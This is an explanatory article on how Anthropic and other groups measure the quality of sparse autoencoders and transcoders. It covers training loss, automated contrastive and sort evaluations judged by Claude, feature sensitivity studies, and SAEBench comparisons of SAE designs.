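# Anthropic's Quantitative Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoder Quality

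## Why training loss and hand inspection were not enough, 2023 to mid-2024

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to split that activity into parts a person can understand. These parts are called features, and each should ideally stand for one concept, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. By May 2024, the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had trained SAEs with up to 34 million features but had no settled way of telling a good SAE from a bad one. In the August 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's series of informal research notes, the team described two automated tests of how interpretable features are and used them to compare six SAE designs. It called the work preliminary and the tests "not comprehensive", and presented them as a supplement to inspecting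 features by hand. The need for such tests dates back to the first SAEs the team trained.

### How an SAE works

For every token it reads (a word or a piece of one), a language model computes long lists of numbers, its activations. Each entry in these lists is called a neuron, and neurons tend to respond to unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suggested that the cause was superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each concept. This can work if only a few concepts are present at a time. Each combination amounts to a direction in the space of activations, and an SAE is an attempt to recover those directions.

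It has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of feature activations, most of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from that list. In the April 2024 number of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) the team wrote its standard version, now usually known as the vanilla SAE, as follows:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_d$$

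Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's activation vector and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ the rebuilt version. $W_e$ and $W_d$ are the weights of the encoder and decoder, and $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ are constant offsets; training sets all four. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entry $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is active, and column $i$ of the decoder, $W_{d,i}$, is that feature's direction. Training minimizes this loss over a large set $X$ of activation vectors:

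$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in X}\Big(\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert W_{d,i}\rVert_2\Big)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, or mean squared error (MSE). The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with feature activations and so pushes most features to zero; $\lambda$ sets its strength. Each activation is multiplied by the length of its decoder column, $W_{d,i}$, because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing its output, by shrinking its feature activations and lengthening its decoder columns to compensate.

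Researchers want a low L0, the average number of features active on a token. Because a count gives no usable gradient, training uses an L1 penalty instead. Evaluation loss is the sum of reconstruction error and this sparsity penalty, measured after training.

Sparsity and accuracy pull against each other. The April update gave results for three SAEs on the MLP layer (the block of neurons) of a one-layer model, each with 131,072 features and differing only in $\lambda$:

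| Penalty $\lambda$ | L0 | Normalized MSE | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
| 5 | 38.7 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| 10 | 20.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% |

For the last column, the experimenter replaces the running model's real activations with the rebuilt ones and measures how much worse the model gets at predicting text. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) defines the score so that a perfect reconstruction gets 100% and one that hurts prediction as much as setting the activations to zero gets 0%.

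Going from $\lambda = 2$ to $\lambda = 10$ cuts the number of active features to a fifth and more than quadruples the error. The table doesn't show which of the three SAEs is best. Their total losses can't be compared, as Anthropic warned, because $\lambda$ is part of the loss. The team picked the coefficient whose features proved most useful in later interpretability work, so the numerical procedure still depended on human judgement about features.

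### Judging features without an answer key

Researchers can check an image classifier's answers against labels, but they have no list of the concepts inside a language model to check a sparse autoencoder's features against, and nobody knows how long that list would be. Toy models are the exception, because the experimenter plants the features and so knows them in advance. Bricken and colleagues called them crucial to their early progress.

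For real models, the same group looked hard for a single metric to guide their work. They first thought the best SAE would minimize the total information needed to describe the SAE's code and the data together. But some runs with hundreds of features active per token scored better than sparser ones, and the measure did not generally track how interpretable the features looked. They instead relied on a mixture of reading features by hand, reconstruction error, toy models and feature density, meaning how many features fire at all and on what share of tokens. Reading by hand was not fully reliable either, since some features that first looked like nonsense made sense after longer study.

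Hand inspection could be very thorough. For one feature that seemed to respond to Arabic script, Bricken and colleagues built an independent score of how likely each stretch of text was to be in that script. Such text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When they switched the feature off, the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse. But this method worked because Arabic script is a defined set of characters. Nobody can write a comparable formula for text about fantasy games, and the group said it had chosen these features because they were easy to analyze.

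The number of features also made hand inspection difficult. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. They illustrated features with passages from the 20 texts that activated each one most strongly. They also used automated interpretability, which others had first proposed in 2023 for neurons. In this method, a language model first writes an explanation of a feature from examples of text that activates it. A second model call uses the explanation to predict how active the feature will be on each token, and the score measures how closely the predictions match the actual activations. With Claude 3 Opus used for both steps, 100 random features scored significantly better on average than 100 random neurons.

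That is good evidence that SAE features beat neurons, though that is a low bar. It does not rank one SAE against another, and the scores need a baseline. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) ran a similar procedure with Google's Gemini Flash and included an SAE with random, untrained weights. The untrained SAE scored markedly worse than the trained ones, but its average score was clearly above zero.

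Human ratings were also imprecise. In the same paper, five raters judged 405 features from 81 SAEs of three designs, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether a feature mostly stood for one thing. The designs scored about the same, but with five features per SAE, only a large difference would have been detectable.

### The tanh penalty

An episode in early 2024 involving shrinkage, a known side effect of the L1 penalty, showed how far the standard metrics could mislead. The penalty drives every active feature below its proper value because it penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues gave a minimal example of an SAE with one feature, $\lambda = 1$ and a true value of 1. The loss is $(1-f)^2 + f$, which is smallest at $f = 1/2$, so the trained SAE outputs half the correct value even though it could have output the exact one.

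In the February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Adam Jermyn and three colleagues reported trying to fix this by replacing the L1 penalty on a feature activation $x$ with $(A/B)\tanh(Bx)$, where $A$ and $B$ are constants. Near zero, this curve has slope $A$, like an L1 penalty, so it still discourages weak activations. It flattens out for large activations, so it does little to shrink strongly active features.

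The change improved the SAEs on the usual measures, L0 and loss recovered taken together, often by a wide margin. But when the team looked at the new features, it found them much harder to interpret. It traced the problem to features that fired very often, some on more than 10% of tokens. A feature that fires that often is unlikely to represent anything as narrow as Arabic script.

L0 is a poor way to detect this. It equals the sum of all the features' firing rates, so a feature active on one token in ten adds only 0.1, and fifty such features add 5. A modest number of vague, frequently active features can therefore do a lot of the reconstruction while raising L0 only slightly.

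Jermyn and colleagues varied both constants over a wide range and tried several changes to the architecture, but nothing fixed the problem. They wondered whether L1 helps because it penalizes strong activations. Under the simplest form of that theory, a heavy enough tanh penalty would remove the frequently active features, but it did not. They set the method aside without a solid explanation. A retest that August no longer showed the problem.

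### Loss as a proxy

Two months later, in its April update, Anthropic nevertheless adopted training loss as its working guide. It said it had no "gold-standard method" for assessing an SAE but had found the loss a useful proxy. With one number to minimize, the team could work out how to divide a computing budget between more features and longer training, and it used the resulting trends to plan the 34-million-feature run. As a rule of thumb, it welcomed any change to the training recipe that consistently lowered loss by at least 1%, or that simplified the recipe while keeping loss about the same.

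L0 would have been a worse guide. In some cases, training twice as long with half as many features changed MSE and L1 by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%.

The April position conflicts less with the tanh result than it first appears to, because the two relied on different measures. The February comparison used L0 and loss recovered, while the April proxy was reconstruction error plus the L1 penalty, applied to SAEs that were all trained with that penalty. Templeton and colleagues wrote in May that the proxy held only for a reasonable choice of the L1 coefficient. The team also wrote in April that reading features by hand remained important, because the link between loss and usefulness was imperfect and might not hold at larger scale.

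### The criticism of May 2024

*Scaling Monosemanticity* drew wide attention on May 21, 2024, and Stephen Casper (2024) responded sharply the same day in *EIS XIII*. Two weeks earlier, he had published ten predictions about the paper, and he judged that it met only the first three. He praised the experiments but described the approach as relying on illustrative examples and "cherry-picked proofs of concept". He wanted SAEs to be compared with existing ways of editing or steering a model on a practical task chosen in advance.

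A post on the forum LessWrong, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, welcomed the work but questioned the evidence for the features themselves. Anthropic's own plot for the Golden Gate Bridge feature showed that it tracked the bridge at high activation. But by the author's reading of the plot, at least 90% of the feature's activations were weak, and Anthropic's automated method rated the bridge as irrelevant to a typical text where the feature was active. The author also took 22 safety-related features from the 1-million-feature SAE, looked for related features in the largest SAE, and found 7. This count is rough because it is one reader's comparison of short descriptions, but it suggests that the features an SAE finds may depend partly on the training run. The post also listed the lack of a gold standard among the work's continuing limitations.

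Anthropic had already conceded much of the factual criticism. Templeton and colleagues wrote that the four features they showcased were not representative, that features were less specific at weaker activations, and that they had struggled to measure how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present. Under the heading "Inability to Evaluate", they said it was unclear how to trade error against sparsity, or how they would know if they had done it well. When commenters quoted that passage to Casper, he called their points "basically fair" but replied that confident headline claims still left the public with the wrong impression. He had also called for practical comparisons, which a better measure of interpretability would not by itself provide.

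### Gated and TopK designs

Meanwhile, other laboratories were producing SAEs with better numbers. The Gated SAE, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in April 2024, is designed to reduce shrinkage. One part of its encoder decides whether a feature is on, another estimates how strongly, and the sparsity penalty applies only to the first. It needed about half as many active features as a vanilla SAE for comparable accuracy, even when the vanilla SAE had 50% more features to compensate for using less training compute. The TopK SAE, from OpenAI, has no sparsity penalty. It keeps the $K$ largest values in the encoder's output and sets the rest to zero, so the designer chooses the sparsity directly.

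Both designs gave lower error than vanilla SAEs at the same L0. After the tanh episode, that result was not enough to show that they were better, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues cited the tanh note when they cautioned that such metrics are incomplete. Their small double-blind study found Gated features about as interpretable as vanilla ones and could not establish which were better.

Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly at Anthropic compared TopK and Gated SAEs with the standard design. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the team's news feed, dates the comparison to June 28, 2024. According to Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind, human raters found TopK and Gated features similarly interpretable, but TopK SAEs had more features that fired very often, and these tended to be less interpretable when the SAE as a whole was not very sparse. The same problem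 had appeared with tanh, though it was perhaps milder here. In the DeepMind group's own SAEs of 131,000 features, fewer than 0.06% of features fired on more than a tenth of tokens.

Evaluation loss was not a fair way to compare the designs. A vanilla SAE is trained to lower the L1 penalty and a TopK SAE is not, so a score that includes the penalty favours the vanilla SAE. L0 has the opposite bias, and Anthropic cautioned in August that the new designs might score better on it merely because they optimize it more directly. To compare the features themselves, the team built the contrastive eval and the sort eval, in which Claude reads a feature's examples and predicts where the feature will activate.

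## The two automated tests of August 2024

Jack Lindsey, Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly described both tests in a short note in Anthropic's August update. The tests are a form of automated interpretability that skips the written explanation the earlier method depended on. Claude sees fragments of text that activate a feature, with activation values for the strongest tokens, as a researcher would when inspecting the feature by hand. It then makes a prediction about new text. Every question has two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50%.

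The three researchers called interpretability "nebulous" and wrote that their tests measure only one notion of it: how well someone can predict where else a feature will fire after seeing some of the places it does. They expected that fully assessing an SAE would require a varied set of evaluations.

### The contrastive eval

Researchers often look for the feature behind a concept by comparing two prompts, one with the concept and one without. A feature that is active on only one of them should relate to the difference, but the team found that this method often fails. A "flower" feature might fire on a description of one kind of flower but not on another, although both fit the label. Either the feature does not track a clean concept or people have interpreted it too broadly. The contrastive eval measures how severe this problem is.

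Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, restated the procedures of both tests when they applied them to a newer kind of dictionary. Together with the prompts that Anthropic published in August, their account gives these steps for the contrastive eval:

1. Claude receives a concept from a list of about 100, which includes apples, World War II, sarcasm, survivorship bias and unbalanced parentheses in code.
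2. It writes two sentences. The first involves the concept. The second does not, but is otherwise as close as possible to the first in content, wording and structure.
3. The researchers run the model under study on both sentences and collect the features that are active on one and silent on the other.
4. For each of these features, Claude sees the feature's examples and the two sentences, reasons step by step, and picks the sentence that activates the feature. It has to guess even when it is unsure.

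Suppose the concept is the taste of coffee, and Claude writes "He enjoyed the taste of the coffee" and "He enjoyed the warmth of the coffee". If a feature's examples are all about flavor, the first sentence is the obvious choice. If they are about coffee in general, Claude has to guess, because both sentences mention coffee. When such a feature fires on only one of them, Claude will be right about half the time. This is the flower problem, and it pulls the score toward 50%.

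The concept is used only to create a contrast between the two sentences, so a feature that enters the test may respond to an incidental difference in wording, and may be active on the sentence without the concept. The test excludes any feature that is inactive on both sentences, even if it should have been active on one. It therefore never covers a feature that none of the sentences activates, such as one for a little-known town.

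The team averaged the results in two ways. The raw average is the share of correct guesses. The weighted average gives a guess more weight when the feature was strongly active. Let $c_i$ be 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Let $a_i$ be the feature's activation on the sentence that activates it, divided by the highest activation that feature reaches anywhere in the SAE's training data. Then, over $n$ guesses:

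$$\text{raw} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i, \qquad \text{weighted} = \frac{\sum_i a_i c_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

In an invented example, three guesses are right, wrong and right, at normalized activations of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. The raw average is 2/3, or 67%. The weighted average is 1.4/1.5, or 93%, because the one mistake came at a weak activation. If the wrong guess were instead the one at 0.9, the raw average would still be 67%, but the weighted average would drop to 0.6/1.5, or 40%.

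The weighted version therefore gives higher scores to SAEs whose features are clear when strongly active, and vagueness at weak activations lowers the score only slightly. This is defensible because a strong activation contributes more to the rebuilt vector, but weak activations can be much more common. A weighted score would mostly hide off-topic activations like those that *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* had criticized in the Golden Gate Bridge feature, whereas a raw score would reflect them because it counts every nonzero activation equally.

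### The sort eval

In the sort eval, the researchers show Claude the texts that most strongly activate each of two features, then another text that activates only one of them. Claude picks the feature that the new text activates. The score is the share of correct answers. Because the researchers sample features directly from the dictionary, the test does not depend on a list of concepts.

Anthropic had two purposes for the test. The first was to check that each feature has a single meaning, so that its strongest examples predict its other examples. The second was to learn whether a reader could tell apart the features in a cluster, which appear to represent similar concepts but activate in different contexts. In its July update, the team recalled one such cluster in a one-layer model, in which several features all responded to Arabic script but covered different cases of the definite article.

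The sort test shows whether features have a recognizable subject when researchers pair them at random, and whether neighboring features have distinct meanings when the pairs come from one cluster. Two features drawn at random from a large dictionary will usually concern unrelated subjects, such as Arabic script and basketball, so Claude needs only a rough idea of each to place a new text. Two Arabic-script features are much harder to separate, because Claude has to notice when each one fires within the same kind of text. The August case study relied on random pairs, so its sort scores are weak evidence about whether features within a cluster have distinct meanings.

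Random pairs can be easy even for a judge who can only tell which of $K$ equally common topics a feature or a text belongs to. Two random features have different topics with probability $1 - 1/K$, and the judge then answers correctly. Otherwise the judge guesses and is right half the time. The expected error is therefore $1/(2K)$, or 2% for 25 topics. A commenter on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's 2025 forum post about *Circuit Tracing*, compared this 2% with the sort eval error in that work, which was around 10%, and was slightly concerned. By the same formula, a judge who could distinguish only five topics would have a 10% error. A score of 90% on random pairs is therefore far above chance but does not require a precise understanding of any feature.

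### Claude as the judge

A wrong answer in either test can come from a vague feature or from a judge that misread a clear one. The commenter attributed some of the 10% error rate to Claude, but suspected that human judges would also struggle to get below 2%.

Anthropic reported that both tests passed a set of sanity checks after it revised its methods, particularly the prompts. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis of Anthropic's "Circuits Updates August 2024"*, a marketing page by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI.com, the checks found that people also struggled where Claude did, that Claude's reasoning looked sound, that scores improved with longer training and more features, and that scores tracked the SAE's loss. This account is second-hand and gives no figures, but Anthropic's own case study supports the link with loss. The comparison with people would matter most for the judge problem, because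 a better judge would not help much if people fail on the same questions.

The case study used Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model even then, as the judge. In July, Anthropic had found that different versions of Claude mostly agreed when rating how relevant a concept was to a text, though Haiku tended toward all-or-nothing ratings. A weak judge matters less when researchers compare SAEs with one another, since the same judge scores every SAE. But it can still hide real differences if the better SAE's advantage lies in distinctions the judge misses. Scores from two different judges are not directly comparable.

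### Feature sensitivity

Each question in the two tests involves a text on which the feature is active, so neither test measures how many relevant texts the feature misses. A feature that fired on one in ten passages about neuroscience, and on nothing else, could get a perfect score on the sort eval.

Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson had taken up this problem in Anthropic's July 2024 update. They distinguished two probabilities:

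$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{concept present} \mid \text{feature active}), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = P(\text{feature active} \mid \text{concept present})$$

Specificity is easier to estimate than sensitivity, because a researcher can read the texts on which a feature fires. Measuring sensitivity requires a representative collection of texts that contain the concept, whether or not the feature responds to them. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens for each of the four concepts showcased in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and rate from 0 to 10 how relevant the concept was to each snippet. This way, Claude only had to recognize the concept, not invent examples covering every form it might take. The researchers counted a feature as responding if it was active on any token of a relevant snippet.

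The Golden Gate Bridge appeared too rarely to yield enough data. The features for the other three concepts, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions, were mostly inactive where their concept was present. The brain sciences feature did not fire on a passage about axons failing to regrow through scar tissue, which Claude rated 10 out of 10 for relevance to neuroscience. Other features in the dictionary covered the concepts better, but some were less specific. The one that responded to the most transit snippets was hard to interpret. The best result was for tourist attractions, where a feature for their history was active in every snippet rated 9 or higher.

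Turner and colleagues suggested that several features may together represent a broad topic. For example, they found a feature that tended to fire very close to the word "brain", often where the brain sciences feature did not. If so, low sensitivity in a single feature need not mean that the SAE has missed the concept. But they could not account for all the clear instances of a concept by combining interpretable features, and they said the SAE might be missing some of the model's knowledge.

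This method tests a feature against a label a person gave it. If the label is too broad, the feature will look unreliable even if it responds perfectly to something narrower. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoided labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they collected 15 short texts that activated it and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. They then ran the new texts through the model under study and defined the feature's sensitivity as the share that activated it.

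Human raters checked whether the generated texts were fair tests by comparing them with a feature's real examples, without knowing where each text came from. Of 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature, the raters judged 79% indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts. The failures were therefore mostly due to the features rather than the generator.

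The main analysis used an SAE with 1 million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B model. Sensitivity correlated only weakly (0.24) with a standard automated interpretability score. Among 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. Tian and colleagues say many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, though these 82 are about 6% of the group.

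These results look much better than those of July 2024, but the two studies measured different things. Turner and colleagues tested whether a feature covers a whole topic, while Tian and colleagues tested whether it responds to texts very similar to those that already activate it. Together, the studies suggest that most features respond reliably to a narrower pattern than their names describe.

Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. In a family of SAEs on the same Gemma model, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with 1 million. Tian and colleagues also compared smaller SAEs of seven designs on two models, choosing those with an L0 close to 80, and found the same decline in every design. Feature absorption is one known cause of missed activations. A general "math" feature may not fire when a more specific "algebra" feature does, because using one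 feature is sparser than using two.

The size of the decline is less certain than its direction. Tian and colleagues left out features too rare to give 15 examples, and features that stopped firing when the surrounding text was shortened. This removed 51% of the features they sampled from the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79% from the 1-million-feature ones, so the averages describe the more common and simpler features. The decline persisted after they controlled for how often features fire.

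Scores on Anthropic's two tests can instead improve as dictionaries grow, as Ameisen and colleagues found when they increased training time along with dictionary size. They used different models and a different type of dictionary, so the two results do not contradict each other. But a team that chose a dictionary size using only these tests would not notice if its features were missing more of the texts they should fire on.

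### Whether the model uses the feature

A feature can be easy to predict and still have no effect on what the model does next. In May 2026, Anthropic described two features that generally fire on the word "green" and in related contexts, and whose strongest examples looked alike. Both were active on the same token of a question about the color of grass. Suppressing one changed the model's answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature was connected to later features for numerical color codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

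The team then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger judge than Haiku, ranked the features by how likely each was to be that one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and a random order averages 0.5, Claude scored 0.457 when given only the examples that most strongly activated each feature. Information about which later features each one connects to improved the score to 0.381. There were only ten groups, and the researchers had deliberately chosen similar features, which made the task harder than usual. Still, the top examples barely helped here, and they are the main evidence Claude is given in the contrastive and sort evals.

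## The August 2024 case study and later comparisons of SAE designs

To find out whether the newer SAE designs also had features that were easier to understand, Adly Templeton and four colleagues trained SAEs of six designs on what Anthropic described as a medium-sized, non-frontier model. The standard SAE had about 260,000 features and trained on 400 million tokens.

The team added the main change from each outside paper to its own training settings, without trying to reproduce the papers exactly. Those settings probably suited the vanilla SAE best, because the team normally used that design. A new design's win over the vanilla SAE is therefore more convincing, but the new designs are harder to rank against each other, because each might have done better with settings chosen for it.

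### Choosing the metrics

To decide which of its many candidate metrics to trust, the team varied the size and training length of vanilla SAEs. It plotted each metric against evaluation loss, looking for metrics that reliably improved as loss fell. It kept three: the sort eval on random pairs, the weighted contrastive eval and the raw contrastive eval.

To compare training lengths, the researchers scored checkpoints saved during the full run instead of training a separate SAE to each length. The early checkpoints had therefore not gone through the cooldown, when the learning rate falls at the end of training. One checkpoint, trained on only 32 million tokens (8% of the full run), was often an outlier.

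This way of choosing metrics relies on the team's "strong prior" from earlier experiments that lower loss means better features. But the team wanted interpretability tests partly because it was unsure how far to trust the loss. This method could therefore reject a metric because it detected a fault that the loss misses. For example, Tian and colleagues later found that feature sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow, whereas loss usually improves. A sensitivity score would have worsened as loss improved on Anthropic's plots, and the team would have had grounds to drop it.

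The filter was not circular, because neither test uses the loss in its calculation and Claude sees only texts and activation values. The scores followed the loss even so, which is evidence that lower-loss vanilla SAEs have more predictable features. The team then used the metrics to compare different designs, which the filter had not covered. The result was uncertain, because the tanh SAEs of February 2024 had shown that a design could improve on the standard measures and still have worse features. The agreement among the three metrics is weaker evidence, because two of them are averages of the same guesses.

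### Results of the case study

To compare the designs, the team fixed the number of features and the training length and varied the sparsity coefficient. Total loss is not comparable across coefficients, so it plotted curves of each design's L0 and three interpretability metrics against reconstruction error. The better design was the one with higher interpretability scores at the same error.

The new designs beat the vanilla SAE and performed much like one another. The team warned against reading much into the small differences between them, which its tests probably could not measure reliably. The team suggested that ease of use, robustness at larger scale and ease of circuit analysis (tracing how features affect one another) might matter more when choosing among them.

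Anthropic also said the win validated its method of analysis, but one result cannot fully support both the design and the method. If the reason to trust the tests is that designs already thought to be better score higher on them, those scores add little evidence that the designs are better. The earlier correlation with loss is a more independent reason to trust the tests.

The tanh penalty also did better in the case study than it had in February. Tanh SAEs now had about as many frequently active features as the other new designs, and those features were roughly as interpretable. The team's best guess was that the training changes it had announced in April caused the improvement, but it had not removed them one at a time to check. If that is right, tanh failed in February because it was combined with an older training recipe. The August ranking may also depend on the training recipe.

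A rough calculation, which is not Anthropic's, shows why small differences are hard to detect. Suppose two SAEs each score close to a proportion $p$ on $n$ independent guesses. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.8$, each SAE needs about 12,800 guesses for a difference of one percentage point to equal two standard errors. Even then, a real one-point difference would exceed two standard errors only about half the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 25,000 guesses per SAE. For a five-point difference to equal two standard errors, each SAE needs only 512 guesses.

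Guesses in the contrastive eval are not fully independent, because it has only about 100 concepts and many guesses involve the same pair of sentences. This makes the effective sample smaller. But using the same sentences for both SAEs removes some of the noise, since a difficult pair is difficult for both.

Small samples are still common. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared an ordinary SAE with a design that stores fewer learned values, using 25 features per design and two language models as judges. The judges could name a concept for all 25 of the ordinary SAE's features, 24 (96%) of those from a moderately compressed version and 21 (84%) of those from a heavily compressed one. The paper called the moderate version statistically indistinguishable from the ordinary SAE, but a sample this small could miss a sizable difference.

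### Transcoders in 2025

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues used the two tests on transcoders. An SAE rebuilds the activations it reads, whereas a transcoder reads the input to an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output. A transcoder's features can therefore stand in for the layer's computation. A per-layer transcoder does this for one layer. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.

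The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders with 300,000 to 10 million features on an 18-layer model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They compared these transcoders with per-layer transcoders and with the model's own neurons. Because neurons are easier to interpret when strongly active, they zeroed neuron activations below a cutoff and tried a range of cutoffs. This is a tougher baseline than the random neurons used in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, since a high cutoff improves the neurons' interpretability score but also increases error.

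Cross-layer transcoders beat per-layer ones on every metric, and both did far better than the neurons at any cutoff. The researchers also used the interpretability scores to make other comparisons fair. They chose a cutoff at which neurons scored about as well as the smallest dictionaries, then compared how well each method explained the model's computation. For this purpose, the tests only need to show that two methods are about equally interpretable.

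Some of the clearest differences between the two kinds of transcoder appeared in circuit analysis, which the August case study had suggested might matter more than small score differences. Ameisen and colleagues graphed how features influence one another and, eventually, the model's output. For one example prompt, the share of influence from input to output that passed only through features, never through unexplained error, was 61% with the cross-layer transcoder and 37% with per-layer ones. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder, compared with 3.7 for per-layer ones.

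Shorter paths are easier to read but can be less faithful to the model. On the capital-city prompt, the per-layer graph had a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer graph reduced them to features in the first layer, which removes repetition but can hide a real process. For example, it did not show features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another across layers, as the per-layer graph did.

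Even with these metrics, researchers still looked at features directly. Ameisen and colleagues called interpretability "ultimately a qualitative property" and considered viewing features in action the best way to judge it. They found their graph metrics useful for tracking progress and finding prompts on which the method did poorly, but did not treat them as quantities to optimize.

### SAEBench

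The August team wanted more and better evaluations. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), by a separate group, assembled eight metrics and cited the August result as one of several cases in which automated interpretability had failed to distinguish between SAE designs.

| Metric | What the researchers do |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Substitute the rebuilt activations and measure how well the model still predicts text |
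| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a feature, then predict which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Classify texts using only one or a few features |
| Feature absorption | Look for general features that fail to fire because narrower ones take over |
| RAVEL | Change one fact about a thing, such as the country Paris is in, but not the language spoken there |
| Unlearning | Suppress features to remove hazardous biology knowledge and check that other knowledge survives |
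| Spurious correlation removal | Switch off features to rid a classifier of a misleading cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Switch off the features for one category and check that classifiers for other categories still work |

The SAEBench group trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs: vanilla, TopK, BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU, P-annealing and Matryoshka. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features and covered a wide range of sparsity levels. The group trained them all on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. This makes the comparison cleaner than one between SAEs from different laboratories, though training details still mattered. According to the project's web page, Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* (2024), the group revised its training code for vanilla SAEs and standardized its settings after a first release in December 2024.

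The automated interpretability score can't be compared directly with Anthropic's scores because the baselines differ. For each feature, the judge is given 14 texts, of which 4 activate the feature and 10 are random. A judge that always answered "inactive" would be right about 71% of the time, whereas chance on Anthropic's tests is 50%.

Absorption, such as when an "algebra" feature keeps a "math" feature from firing, doesn't necessarily make reconstruction worse. If the algebra feature's direction also includes the "math" component, the SAE can reconstruct the activation just as well with the math feature off. The "math" feature then means "math, except algebra", but its strongest examples may not show this exception.

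To measure absorption, Karvonen and colleagues used a concept with known answers, the first letter of a word. They trained a simple classifier, or probe, to find the direction $\mathbf{p}$ that represents a given letter in the model's activations. Then they identified the SAE's main features for that letter and looked for words where these did not account for the full signal but other features made up for it. A feature's contribution to the signal is its activation multiplied by the dot product of $\mathbf{p}$ and the feature's direction, scaled to length one. If the main features together contribute $m$ and the others $r$, the word's score is

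$$\frac{r}{m+r}$$

With $m = 1$ and $r = 3$, the score is 0.75. Other words that the probe classifies correctly count as 0, and the SAE's overall score is the average.

At an L0 of 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on five of the eight metrics, including absorption, RAVEL and spurious correlation removal. They use nested dictionaries, and training requires the smaller ones to reconstruct the activations without help from the rest. A math feature in a small dictionary has to fire on algebra, because the algebra feature may exist only in a larger one. This requirement makes reconstruction slightly less accurate than with TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at a given L0.

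In one test of spurious correlation removal, the researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it also learned to rely on gender. They then switched off 20 features related to gender and tested the classifier on a balanced set. The score is the gain in accuracy as a share of the largest possible gain. For example, if accuracy rose from 60% to 75%, and a classifier trained on the right concept reached 90%, the score would be 0.5. On this metric and on absorption, hierarchical designs like Matryoshka led by 30–40%, a far larger gap than any among the new designs in the August tests.

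Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the others at an L0 above 200. Their advantage in spurious correlation removal also disappeared on Pythia-160M, which is much smaller than Gemma 2 2B, the model behind the main results. Karvonen and colleagues attributed this to the smaller model representing concepts such as professions less well. That is plausible, but the evidence for the Matryoshka advantage comes mainly from one family of models and a few labeled concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) also questioned the reliability of the metrics.

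The vanilla SAE did worse than every other design on loss recovered, absorption, RAVEL and the two tests that switch features off. This supports Anthropic's main August conclusion with different models and mostly different metrics. The exception was classifying texts using a single feature, where vanilla SAEs with an L0 above 200 did best.

Larger dictionaries generally improved automated interpretability and loss recovered in every SAE design, but they worsened absorption in all of them, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. The larger SAEs may have needed more than the fixed 500 million training tokens, but public SAEs with up to 1 million features showed the same pattern. Anthropic's 2024 filter would therefore have tended to screen out absorption, like sensitivity, because absorption grows as the number of features rises and reconstruction improves.

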